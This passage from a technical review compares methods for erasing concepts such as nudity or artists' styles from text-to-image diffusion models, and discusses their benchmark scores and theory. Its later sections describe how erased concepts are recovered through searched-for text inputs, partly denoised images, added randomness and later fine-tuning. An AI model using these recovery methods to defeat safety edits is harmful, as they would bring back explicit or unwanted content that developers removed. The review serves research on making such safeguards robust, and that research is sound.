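| ESD's default, η = 1 | 0.003% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.0014 |
| Lowest possible average p(y\|x) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.001 |

The marginal lowers the concept's average probability by a factor of 16 and keeps all the variety of the original model's unprompted images. But it changes the user's results drastically, since a prompt that used to give a painting 98% of the time now gives a photograph 70% of the time. The substitute avoids this but leaves more of the style in the images, because the style is a kind of painting.

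ESD's default lowers the average by another factor of 24, almost entirely by reducing variety. Other paintings fall from 28% to 0.8%, although their probability of matching the name is only 5%. For photographs that probability is 0.1%, and dividing by the probabilities gives photographs 50 times as much extra weight as other paintings. The outcome therefore depends mostly on small probabilities that a generator may estimate badly. At the lowest possible average, a real generator with many kinds of photograph might produce only the few kinds that fit the name least.

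By comparison, p(x|not y) removes 95% of the paintings in the style and changes almost nothing else. Almost nine-tenths of its remaining average of 0.015 comes from the other paintings, which never showed the style. For rare concepts, the marginal is almost as good and much easier to train towards, but for something as common as nudity, the difference could justify estimating a base rate.

The table assumes that training reaches its target. In *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) found that their own method, which trains towards an unconditional prediction, removed more nudity than ESD at η = 3, although by the formula ESD should have removed more. They generated 5,000 pictures from prompts made of a country's name and the word "body". A detector found nudity in 74% of the original model's pictures, 14% of those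 from the better version of ESD and 1.7% of those from their method. The methods also differed in how they generated training pictures and averaged the weights, so the choice of target is only one influence on the result.

### A target that moves

Kim and colleagues call their method Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD). Its loss differs from MiM-MU's in one symbol:

‖ε̂ₑ(xₜ|y) − ε̂ₑ(xₜ)‖²

Both predictions come from the edited model. SDD uses the unconditional prediction as the target and blocks its gradient, so each update is meant to change only the conditional prediction. But the two predictions share weights, so the update changes the target too.

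If the target changes during training, a loss of zero guarantees only that the concept's name has the same effect as an empty prompt. A model that generated every image in the unwanted style would also have zero loss. MiM-MU's fixed target rules this out.

SDD starts from the original model, so it doesn't move directly to that extreme, but long training causes damage. Kim and colleagues saw geometric patterns and single-colour backgrounds unrelated to the prompt. To limit the damage, they keep a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slow running average of the trained weights. This copy generates the training pictures and becomes the final model. After erasure, the directly trained model produced photorealistic pictures for the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", while the averaged copy produced sunflower paintings without his style. The shift to photographs would be expected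 if most unprompted pictures are photographs.

Cheng and colleagues make two criticisms of SDD. The first is that SDD computes the gap in its loss from the edited model, which gradually loses the ability to recognise the concept. This objection is weak because the difference in MiM-MU's loss also shrinks during training, as it should in any loss that approaches its minimum. Their second objection, that SDD's target drifts away from the original model, is stronger. When they continued training with both methods on one object and one style, SDD's retention collapsed, while MiM-MU's levelled off at a high value. But the two methods also use different training pictures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of MiM-MU's fixed target.

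An unconditional target also helps when a developer wants to erase several concepts at once. ESD would have to add together a push away from each concept, and these pushes can cancel one another. SDD uses the empty prompt as the target for every concept. It generates each training picture from one randomly chosen concept, then uses a prompt listing all of them. With 20 harmful concepts erased at once, the detector found nudity in 13% of SDD's pictures and 47% of ESD's.

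*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) applies SDD to a concept represented in the prompt by a learned vector instead of a word. It also reports that the conditional and unconditional predictions generally differ most at the middle steps of denoising, so those steps probably contribute most to losses of this kind.

### How good a stand-in is the empty prompt?

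MiM-MU has no access to p(x), so it uses the original model's prediction for an empty prompt. The model learned to make this prediction because its developers replaced a random share of the training captions with empty text. The prediction therefore approximates an average over the training pictures. Those pictures need not resemble what people ask for, and they may include the unwanted concept.

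Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, also use the unconditional prediction as a neutral fallback. In the usual form of negative prompting, the sampler starts from the prediction for the unwanted concept and moves towards the prediction for the user's prompt. Some adversarial prompts make these two predictions almost equal, so the sampler follows the unwanted concept. If it instead starts from the unconditional prediction and adds the difference between the two predictions, those prompts leave it following the unconditional prediction. This is safer, but the unwanted concept can still appear if the model produces it without a prompt.

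Guidance creates another discrepancy, because the guidance term is zero if the edited model predicts the same noise for the concept's name as for an empty prompt. The user then gets an unguided picture, without the sharpening that guidance normally provides. In practice the two predictions won't be exactly equal, and a guidance weight of 7.5 magnifies the remaining difference.

MiM-MU also holds only the target fixed, so the edited model's own unconditional prediction can shift because the weights are shared. This affects retention, since the unconditional prediction is used to generate every guided image. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with and without extra losses that hold the unconditional prediction at its original value, and the model retained other celebrities less well without these losses. Adding such a loss to MiM-MU would take little extra computation, although it would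 be a mild form of the compensation that Cheng and colleagues want to avoid.

The marginal target covers only the concept's name on its own. People more often write prompts such as "a dog in Van Gogh style", and sampling from p(x) for the whole prompt would lose the dog as well as the style. The obvious target for such a prompt is the original model's prediction for "a dog", and Kumari and colleagues train towards something close to this. MiM-MU's loss does not specify this behaviour. If the edited model still draws the dog, it is because the change to the name's effect carries over to longer prompts and the other words keep their effects.

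## How well does the method work in experiments?

Cheng and colleagues ran their main tests on the benchmark from *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). Earlier papers on erasure usually checked whether a concept was gone but seldom measured what else the model had lost. Every picture in this benchmark shows one of 20 kinds of object in one of 60 styles, so after erasing a style, researchers can test whether the model still produces the other styles and all the objects.

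### The benchmark and its measures

The pictures began as 400 photographs, 20 of each kind of object. Fotor, a commercial photo-editing service, converted each photograph into all 60 styles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the converted images, with captions such as "An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style". Every test starts from this fine-tuned model. They also trained classifiers to recognise the styles and the objects. They used 50 of the styles as erasure targets and held back the other ten for future work.

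Each style is close to a uniform filter, which makes it easy to score. The style classifier labels 98.8% of the fine-tuned generator's pictures correctly. When the generator was instead fine-tuned on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, a classifier recognised the artist in only 41.2% of its pictures. The drawback of these filter-like styles is that "Van Gogh style" means a single visual effect, which is probably easier to separate from other concepts than a painter's whole work.

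The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is also old and small. It dates from 2022 and has about a billion parameters, compared with 12 billion in FLUX.1-schnell. Cheng and colleagues report no results for a newer model.

The benchmark has four main measures:

- *Unlearning accuracy* measures removal. It is the share of pictures, made from prompts that name the erased concept, that the classifier does not assign to that concept.
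- *In-domain retention* is the share of correctly classified pictures for other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the erasure of a style.
- *Cross-domain retention* is the same share for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the erasure of a style.
- *FID* measures the quality of the pictures, and lower is better.

In the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark, unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier does not assign to the erased concept. Cheng and colleagues state the opposite definition, but their main table treats higher values as better and its figures for older methods match those in *UnlearnCanvas*, so their numbers follow the benchmark's definition.

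A ruined picture can count as a successful removal, because the removal succeeds whenever the classifier assigns some other label. After Zhang and colleagues erased objects with ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the pictures often contained no clear object. They looked like waves or foliage, and the classifier mostly labelled them "Sea" or "Trees". ESD scored badly on removing "Sea", apparently because its failed pictures still looked like waves.

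### Erasing one concept

To erase a style with MiM-MU, Cheng and colleagues used 60 benchmark pictures in that style, three for each kind of object. They fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, for 30 passes through the pictures, with only the style's name as the prompt. They erased each of the 50 styles and 20 objects separately and averaged the results.

The main competitor is SalUn (saliency unlearning), which had the best balance of removal and retention in the original benchmark. SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for a concept, then trains those weights to produce a different concept instead. It also trains on concepts the model should keep, so it relies on compensation, unlike ESD and SDD (the self-distillation method of Kim and colleagues).

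| Measure | MiM-MU | SalUn | SDD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a style: removal | 80.12% | 86.26% | 83.79% | 98.58% |
| Erasing a style: other styles kept | 93.99% | 90.39% | 75.28% | 80.97% |
| Erasing a style: objects kept | 93.18% | 95.08% | 77.38% | 93.96% |
| Erasing an object: removal | 81.14% | 86.91% | 84.31% | 92.15% |
| Erasing an object: other objects kept | 91.41% | 96.35% | 79.71% | 55.78% |
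| Erasing an object: styles kept | 96.65% | 99.59% | 85.51% | 44.23% |
| Average of the six | 89.42% | 92.77% | 81.00% | 77.61% |
| FID | 49.14 | 61.05 | 70.40 | 65.55 |

MiM-MU has the best FID of the eleven methods that Cheng and colleagues compare, and its average is second only to SalUn's. However, it removes less than the other three methods in the table, and the classifier still detects the erased concept in about one in five images.

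The average favours methods that change little, because it includes two retention scores for every removal score. An unedited model would score about 67%, higher than one of the eleven methods. If removal and retention had equal weight, the averages would be 91.0% for SalUn, 87.2% for MiM-MU, 82.1% for ESD and 81.8% for SDD. MiM-MU's lead over ESD would shrink from 12 percentage points to 5.

The removal scores also show that MiM-MU fell well short of its own target, reaching 81% for objects and 80% for styles. If an edited model ignored the erased object's name and followed only the rest of the prompt, removal would average 95%. This is because the classifier gives each picture one of 20 object labels, so the erased object would still turn up in 5% of pictures, averaged over the 20 objects. The same reasoning gives at least 98% for the 50 styles.

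One possible reason is that MiM-MU trains on the concept's name alone, while the test prompts are whole sentences, so removal depends on how well the edit carries over to longer prompts. Guidance magnifies any remaining effect of the name, and Zhang and colleagues used a guidance weight of 9 when they selected their starting model.

With longer prompts, the marginal target could in theory remove other parts of the request along with the erased concept, such as the dog in "a dog in Van Gogh style". This doesn't seem to happen much. In the examples for "Monet style", MiM-MU drew the requested objects without the style, whereas SalUn failed to draw some of them. But Cheng and colleagues chose these examples, and none of the four measures tests for this problem, because the retention prompts leave out the erased name.

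### What the comparison can say about the theory

MiM-MU's loss is the same as ESD's without negative guidance, or SDD's with a fixed target. MiM-MU also trains on different pictures from the other two methods, so the table does not show how much of any difference in their results comes from the choice of target and how much from the pictures.

Cheng and colleagues don't report two simple experiments that would help: running ESD with its negative guidance switched off, and running SDD with the original model's unconditional prediction as the target. They also don't report the mutual information between the concept's name and the edited models' images, so we can't tell from their results whether the method reduced it. Good scores are much stronger evidence that the plain loss works than that the information-theoretic argument is right, since someone could have arrived at the same loss by simplifying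 ESD.

The same limitation applies to the longer training runs on the object "Flame" and the style "Abstractionism", in which SDD's retention collapsed and MiM-MU's did not. Cheng and colleagues write that unlearning accuracy declined for both methods in these runs. Under the benchmark's definition, a decline would mean that the concepts were coming back, so Cheng and colleagues may have used their reversed definition here.

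All these results for MiM-MU come from one group's preprint. The main table's figures for SalUn and ESD match those in *UnlearnCanvas* to two decimal places, so Cheng and colleagues apparently copied them and ran only MiM-MU and SDD themselves. This is normal for a benchmark, but FID depends on the number of images and how they are processed, so some of the gap between 49.14 and 61.05 could come from differences in how the two groups calculated it.

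Neither paper gives error bars. Zhang and colleagues say their results had a variance below 1%. Cheng and colleagues generated pictures from five random seeds, which shows how much results vary between pictures but not between training runs.

### Damage outside the compensated concepts

Cheng and colleagues argue that compensation is unreliable because developers can't easily find all the damage that erasure does. They also can only repair it for the concepts they train on, and a generator handles far more concepts than anyone could list.

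Their main example is SalUn's erasure of Van Gogh's style, with compensation on the benchmark's 20 objects. Pictures in other styles, such as "Ink Art" and "Artist Sketch", still got worse, and so did ordinary scenes such as a kitchen. They then measured the damage with captions from COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, which neither method had used in training. Their second measure was the score from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text.

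| Model | FID on COCO captions | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 37.31 | 0.2780 |
| After SalUn | 49.74 | 0.2761 |
| After MiM-MU | 34.42 | 0.2780 |

SalUn's FID is clearly worse after erasure, but its CLIP score barely changed, so these results give little support to the claim that SalUn's pictures no longer match their prompts.

The generator's FID is better after erasure with MiM-MU than before, which is odd for a method that is supposed to leave other concepts alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the benchmark's stylised pictures had made the generator worse at ordinary photographs, and that erasure repaired some of this damage. If so, erasure would not bring the same improvement to an ordinary generator, which has no such damage to repair.

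The size of this test is also unclear. The main text calls the captions COCO-10k, but the appendix refers to a COCO-1k subset. FID depends on the number of images, so the three values can be compared with one another but not with FIDs from other papers.

Cheng and colleagues also treat SalUn's higher FID on the main benchmark as evidence that compensation cannot fully restore quality. But the method of Kumari and colleagues, which Cheng's group also classes as using compensation, has an FID of 54.21, better than every compensation-free method except MiM-MU. Kumari's method removes only 61% of styles and 47% of objects, so its images may be good mainly because it changes the model less. A direct test of compensation would compare SalUn with and without it, or add it to MiM-MU.

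### Erasing several concepts

Developers may receive requests to erase concepts one after another. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by erasing six randomly chosen styles in sequence, each time starting from the previously edited model. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with MiM-MU on the same styles. Retention here is the average of in-domain and cross-domain retention.

| Method | Removal of the first style, after one erasure | Removal of the first style, after six | Retention after one erasure | Retention after six |
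|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiM-MU | 98% | 100% | 90.90% | 67.47% |
| SalUn | 84% | 64% | 85.43% | 60.19% |
| ESD | 100% | 75% | 77.46% | 12.95% |

Later erasures partly brought back the first style with SalUn and ESD, but not with MiM-MU, whose removal scores stayed at 92% or higher for all six styles throughout. MiM-MU's retention was less impressive, falling 23 percentage points between the first erasure and the sixth, compared with 25 for SalUn. Its final retention was higher than SalUn's mainly because it started higher, so avoiding compensation hardly slowed the build-up of damage.

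MiM-MU also removed these six styles much better than the average style. Each scored between 92% and 100% when it was removed, compared with an average of 80% over all 50 styles. SalUn scored about 85% on the six and 86% on the 50. MiM-MU's removal may therefore vary a lot between styles, and the average in the main table doesn't show how badly it does on the hardest ones.

Cheng and colleagues then erased the same six styles at once. MiM-MU scored 98.33% on removal, while SalUn scored 10.83% even after 30 passes through the training data. SalUn kept 98.56% of the other styles and MiM-MU kept 69.44%, but SalUn's figure means little because it had hardly changed the model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gradients for different styles cancel when SalUn adds them up to choose which weights to train, and that its fixed limit on the number of trainable weights leaves too few for each style.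 They did not test either explanation.

MiM-MU's average retention was 81% when it erased the styles together and 67% after six separate erasures, while removal was almost the same. A developer who knows all the unwanted concepts in advance should probably erase them together. The remaining damage was mostly to similar concepts. MiM-MU kept 92.75% of the objects but lost almost a third of the accuracy on other styles.

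### Closely related concepts

The benchmark's categories are fairly distinct, so Cheng and colleagues also tested on dog breeds, flower species and bird species, using three standard image collections. They let SalUn train on the erased class's neighbours but not on the remaining classes. MiM-MU again used no compensation.

| Collection | Method | Removal | Neighbours kept | Other classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
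| Stanford Dogs | MiM-MU | 100% | 37.50% | 70.00% |
| Stanford Dogs | SalUn | 95.83% | 35.83% | 65.61% |
| Oxford Flowers | MiM-MU | 100% | 43.33% | 68.54% |
| Oxford Flowers | SalUn | 66.67% | 44.17% | 67.81% |
| CUB-200 birds | MiM-MU | 95.83% | 47.50% | 67.42% |
| CUB-200 birds | SalUn | 91.67% | 78.33% | 68.30% |

MiM-MU failed most clearly on birds, where it kept only 47.50% of the neighbouring species while SalUn kept 78.33%. But MiM-MU's score for neighbours was still higher on birds than on dogs or flowers. If MiM-MU is a fair guide to what happens without SalUn's compensation, the gap on birds arose because that compensation worked there, whereas it made almost no difference on dogs or flowers.

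Cheng and colleagues claim that MiM-MU kept the other classes better and had lower FIDs on all three collections. But in their table for birds, SalUn kept the other classes slightly better and had the lower FID for neighbours (52.56 against 56.61). MiM-MU had a much lower FID for the other bird species (16.30 against 42.04).

The table gives no scores for the model before erasure. Similar breeds are hard for both generators and classifiers to tell apart, so some of the neighbours may have scored badly from the start. The test may also be small, since every removal score is a multiple of 1/24 and every neighbour score is a multiple of 1/120, which would fit samples of 24 and 120 pictures. With samples of that size, the difference on neighbouring dog breeds would be two pictures, though the difference on birds would still be too large to attribute to chance.

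### Why neighbours suffer

Cheng and colleagues attribute the damage to statistical dependence between concepts, but this only partly explains the damage for bird species. Captions rarely name two species, so the names occur together less often than they would by chance, yet erasing one species still harms the other. The more important causes are probably that similar pictures fit both names and that the names themselves share words, as with the many species called "warbler".

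The structure of the network suggests a more direct explanation. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix W multiplies the vector c that represents a name. Suppose an edit has to change the result for c by an amount d. The smallest change to the matrix that does this is

ΔW = d cᵀ / ‖c‖²

For another name with vector p, the same edit changes the result by

ΔW p = [(c · p) / ‖c‖²] d

If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the neighbour's result moves 80% as far as the target's, in the same direction. The result for a name whose vector is perpendicular to c does not move.

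A penalty for changing other concepts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove this for one popular method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. UCE directly calculates the cross-attention matrices that minimise the squared error on the erased name plus the squared changes on a list of names to preserve. The proof shows that a preserved name still moves at least λ times as far as the erased one, where λ measures how similar the two names' vectors are after a rescaling that depends on the whole list.

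The theorem does not cover MiM-MU, which finds its weights by gradient descent. But MiM-MU changes the same layers, and a gradient step on one of these matrices is a sum of terms with the same form as ΔW above, one for each vector in the prompt. The layers' outputs for similar names should therefore change in similar ways at first, even though the loss has no term for the neighbours.

*Double Projections* avoids the problem by allowing only edits with ΔW p = 0 for every name p on the list. These edits leave the results exactly the same for the listed names and for any weighted sum of their vectors. If the erased name is itself such a sum, no such edit can remove it. According to the abstract, the method performs as well as or better than earlier methods on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX. However, it needs a list of what to protect, and Cheng and colleagues designed MiM-MU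 to work without one.

Cheng and colleagues propose erasing only the information unique to the unwanted name, using the decomposition in *DiffusionPID*, but they have not tried it. This would need no pictures of the neighbouring concepts, although someone would still have to decide which names to compare.

### Similar damage in other methods

*UnlearnCanvas* includes an extreme case of entanglement, in which the target is a combination such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. The edited model should still draw dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's. ESD scored 91% on removal but kept only 5% of the same style with other objects and 15% of the same object in other styles. It kept 84% on unrelated prompts, so testing only those would have missed most of the damage. SalUn kept 62% and 71% respectively, but scored only 42% on removal. The scoring exaggerates the trade-off between removal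 and preservation, because it counts removal as successful only if both the dog and the style disappear.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested more broadly whether related concepts survive erasure. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. Besides ESD and UCE, these were Receler and AdvUnlearn, which train against adversarial prompts, and MACE, which trains a small number of extra parameters. They then prompted for related concepts that should have survived, such as tigers and cheetahs after erasing "cat", or Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. They used more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten pictures per prompt, and classified the pictures with CLIP.

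| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Similar objects recognised | Erased artists still recognised | Similar artists recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

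UCE preserved similar concepts best but left far more of the erased objects than any other method. The other four methods reduced recognition of similar objects by about 20 percentage points. The loss was larger for similar artists. After Receler erased one painter, CLIP recognised similar painters only a third as often as before.

These results partly support what Cheng and colleagues say about compensation. AdvUnlearn trains on COCO captions to preserve the model's general abilities, and Amara and colleagues kept that setting, but it still damaged similar objects and artists. However, ESD uses no compensation and damaged similar objects about as much, so leaving compensation out does not by itself protect them. Any advantage of MiM-MU would have to come from a gentler edit, and Amara and colleagues did not test MiM-MU.

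MiM-MU's gentler edit is supposed to come from using the empty prompt as its target. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the empty prompt as a substitute in a different method, SPEED, which calculates new weights directly. They erased nine concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP still recognised the erased concept in 46% of pictures on average, ranging from 1.5% for "pig" to 85% for "cat" and 97.5% for "dog". When they replaced the empty prompt with a sibling concept (one from the same category that excludes the target) and added other siblings to a list of concepts to preserve, the average fell to 0.5%. Recognition of neighbouring concepts was similar in both cases, at 91% and 93%.

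The empty prompt removed unwanted artists' styles more thoroughly than *SELECT*'s siblings did, but it did substantially more harm to the styles the model was supposed to keep.

SPEED matches the internal representations of prompts, whereas MiM-MU matches noise predictions on pictures, so these results may not carry over to MiM-MU. They do show that substituting an empty prompt for a concept does not always remove the concept effectively or limit the damage to others. In a separate test on ten concepts, Zhang and colleagues found that substitutes far in meaning from the erased concept removed it more strongly but did the most damage, both to related concepts and to concepts in general. Substitutes that overlapped with the erased concept did less damage but left more of it behind.

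## Does low mutual information mean that the model has lost the concept?

The benchmark's removal scores come from prompts that name the erased concept. A good score shows that prompts using the name no longer produce the concept, but other prompts still may. Erasure can either cut the link between the name and certain images or remove the model's ability to make those images, and mutual information between the name and the images measures only the link.

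### What a perfect edit would leave in place

Suppose that training reached the marginal target exactly and changed nothing else. The edited model would then have

q(x|y) = p(x), and q(x|c) = p(x|c) for every other prompt c, including the empty one

The concept's name would no longer be linked to the images, but the concept would still appear at its base rate. Prompts that describe the concept without naming it would work as well as before, because they are among the other prompts c.

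Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that 1% of the original model's unprompted images show the concept.

| Kind of prompt | Share of all prompts | Images showing the concept, original model | Images showing the concept, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the concept | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Describes it without naming it | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Anything else | 98% | 1% | 1% |
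| All prompts together | 100% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The edit works perfectly when the prompt is the concept's name, but the total number of concept images falls by only a third. Cheng and colleagues set out to remove every trace of the concept, but their training target does not require this for any other prompt.

Real edits also affect similar names, so an edit to "Van Gogh" will probably weaken "Vincent" too. Experiments are needed to measure how much it affects descriptions that share no words with the name.

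### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between *guidance-based avoidance* and *destruction-based removal*. In avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when prompted for it, but may keep its knowledge of the concept. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate images of the concept even without a prompt.

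A guided sampler follows ∇ log p(xₜ) + α ∇ log p(y|xₜ). Avoidance changes the second term, and destruction changes the first. MiM-MU's target sets the second term to zero and leaves the first alone, so meeting it perfectly would be pure avoidance.

Lu and colleagues used seven methods, not including MiM-MU, to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two were versions of ESD, one of which changes only the cross-attention layers. Two others were UCE and RECE, which repeats UCE's calculation for inputs that still produce the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a model to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains against inputs found by an automatic search, and gradient ascent directly lowers the likelihood of pictures of the concept.

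They then looked for the concept by searching for text inputs that bring it back, giving the edited model part of a picture to complete, and adding extra randomness during sampling. The table uses figures from the preprint and gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. In the column for unfinished pictures, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest.

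| Method | Concept's name as prompt | Searched-for input | Unfinished picture | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other version | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
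| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's name. In the other tests, UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD still retain much of the concept, while the remaining three retain little of it but do more damage to unrelated concepts.

The test with unfinished pictures is useful here because theory predicts its result for the marginal target, though it is not a practical attack, since anyone who can run the original model doesn't need the edited one. In the earlier example with images at +1 and −1, an edited model that matched the marginal perfectly would produce the concept half the time from pure noise. It would finish a noisy image at +0.8 as the concept 97% of the time, because the unprompted original model would. An edit that leaves p(x) unchanged should therefore do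 badly on this test, however little information the name carries.

In a second version of the test, the original model ran only five steps, and some methods that had seemed robust still produced the concept. RECE's edited models did so in 36.5% of pictures. STEREO's did so in only 3.2%, but this rose to 21.2% when the original model ran ten steps. A picture is harder to steer away from the concept once its layout is in place, so some of this rise might occur even in a model that had lost most of the concept.

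Lu and colleagues also had the edited models fill in the masked centre of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. These figures are weak evidence about the edits, because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the original part outside the mask. The pictures are more informative. The task-vector model, which resisted the search for text inputs, still completed a recognisable *Starry Night*.

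In another test, they tracked each method's images as the erasure got stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace a concept with the same neighbouring concept each time. Both versions of ESD moved towards the varied images that the model makes without a prompt, as one would expect from methods that train towards or past the unconditional prediction.

The later conference version adds a test in which a small classifier steers the sampler towards the concept. Lu and colleagues conclude from the full set of tests that most existing methods avoid a concept rather than remove it. Recovering a concept is good evidence of avoidance, because an edited model can't produce what it no longer represents. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that the concept was destroyed. The search may have missed the right input, and a model that gets only 52% of unrelated concepts right may fail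 to draw the erased one because it draws everything badly. These tests also don't measure the unconditional likelihood. One could estimate it from denoising errors with an empty prompt, or count how often the concept appears in unprompted images.

### Every prompt, or a chosen set

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, explain the problem as a mismatch between the aim of erasure and its training data. The aim covers every prompt a user might type. They write the total probability that a model's images show an unwanted concept e as

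P(e) = sum over all prompts c of p(c) · P(e|c)

Developers train on a chosen set of prompts, such as the concept's name in a few templates. Training lowers P(e|c) for those prompts but is not guaranteed to lower it for others. MiM-MU is an extreme case because it trains on the name alone.

No developer can list every prompt, and Meng and colleagues warn that training on all of them might badly damage the model anyway. They use an upper bound instead. P(e) is an average over prompts, so it can't exceed P(e|c*), where c* is the prompt most likely to produce the concept. In the invented example above, the edit lowers this maximum only from 90% to 80%. The maximum is a poor estimate of P(e), which is 1.8% after the edit, but it better measures what a determined user could obtain.

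Dark Miner tries to lower the maximum by repeating three stages. It searches for the input vector that best helps the edited model denoise a set of concept pictures, checks whether this input produces the concept, and trains the model to treat that input like the neutral prompt "a photo". The loop ends when the search returns an input that fails the check.

Dark Miner is closely related to MiM-MU. The input that makes a picture easiest to denoise also has the highest likelihood ratio, so Dark Miner searches for the input that currently carries the most information about the concept's pictures, whereas MiM-MU targets the same name throughout. Their training losses are also similar, since "a photo" is almost an empty prompt.

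Meng and colleagues report that Dark Miner removes concepts and resists attacks better than seven earlier methods while preserving general image quality. The bound guarantees less than these results may suggest, because the gradient-based search can miss the worst input, and once training lowers the concept's probability for one input, another input becomes the worst. Covering more inputs stops more prompts from producing the concept, but Dark Miner also includes a loss that preserves the model's output for the neutral prompt "a photo". If that prompt sometimes produces the concept, the maximum probability over all prompts can't fall below that rate.

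### Describing a concept with pictures

In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ESD to erase nudity and added more words to the training set to cover more prompts. Removal soon stopped improving as they added words, while image quality got worse. They also found that words with no apparent connection to nudity could still produce explicit images.

Their explanation is that a word represents a visual concept poorly. They took explicit images that the model still produced after erasure, and used CLIP to compare them with the word "nudity" and with the original model's pictures of nudity. The images were much more similar to the pictures than to the word. This is weak evidence, because CLIP often rates two pictures as more similar than a picture and a text that describes it. Meng and colleagues also note that CLIP's image and text spaces are poorly aligned.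 The experiment with extra words is better evidence.

In the Co-Erasing method, the developer describes the concept with both a word and pictures that the model has generated. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which enter the network alongside the vectors for the word. The developer then applies ESD's negative guidance with this combined description as y, and discards the image encoder after training.

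In MiM-MU, the condition y is only a word. Co-Erasing adds a picture to y, which may bring p(y|x) closer to the probability that an image shows the concept, rather than just the probability that a caption would mention it.

Using pictures adds a difficulty because they contain more than the concept. A photograph of a church may also contain trees, so Co-Erasing uses the concept's name to pick out the relevant features. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Text Prompts* that simple use of images can still suppress things that only look similar to the concept. Someone erasing guns, for example, wants the model to keep drawing cameras.

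TICoE widens the verbal description of the concept and makes the visual one more selective. A language model writes many descriptions, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their vectors, so training also covers the region between the descriptions. A second component processes reference pictures at three sizes to help separate the concept from its shape and surroundings. The paper also introduces a measure of how well a model preserves other concepts that share a shape or context with the erased one. Ordinary tests on everyday captions mostly miss this.

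*Beyond Text Prompts* reports more precise removal and better retention than earlier methods. Its training set is larger than MiM-MU's, but the averages stay within the range of the chosen descriptions, apart from a little optional noise. If the language model writes only variations on "church", a prompt that evokes a church in quite different terms may fall outside that range.

### What later fine-tuning brings back

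Developers often fine-tune a released model on new pictures, for instance to add a product or a house style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the new pictures don't show it. They call the effect *concept resurgence*.

They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. They did not choose the pictures to undo the erasure. The table shows how often detectors found the erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after this fine-tuning. EraseDiff and SHS are two other fine-tuning methods, and "unsafe content" means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

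| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
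| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not measured |

The fine-tuning pictures contained none of the erased celebrities, so their faces must still have been in the models' weights. In some tests, an erased object appeared even when the prompt named something else, such as a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane.

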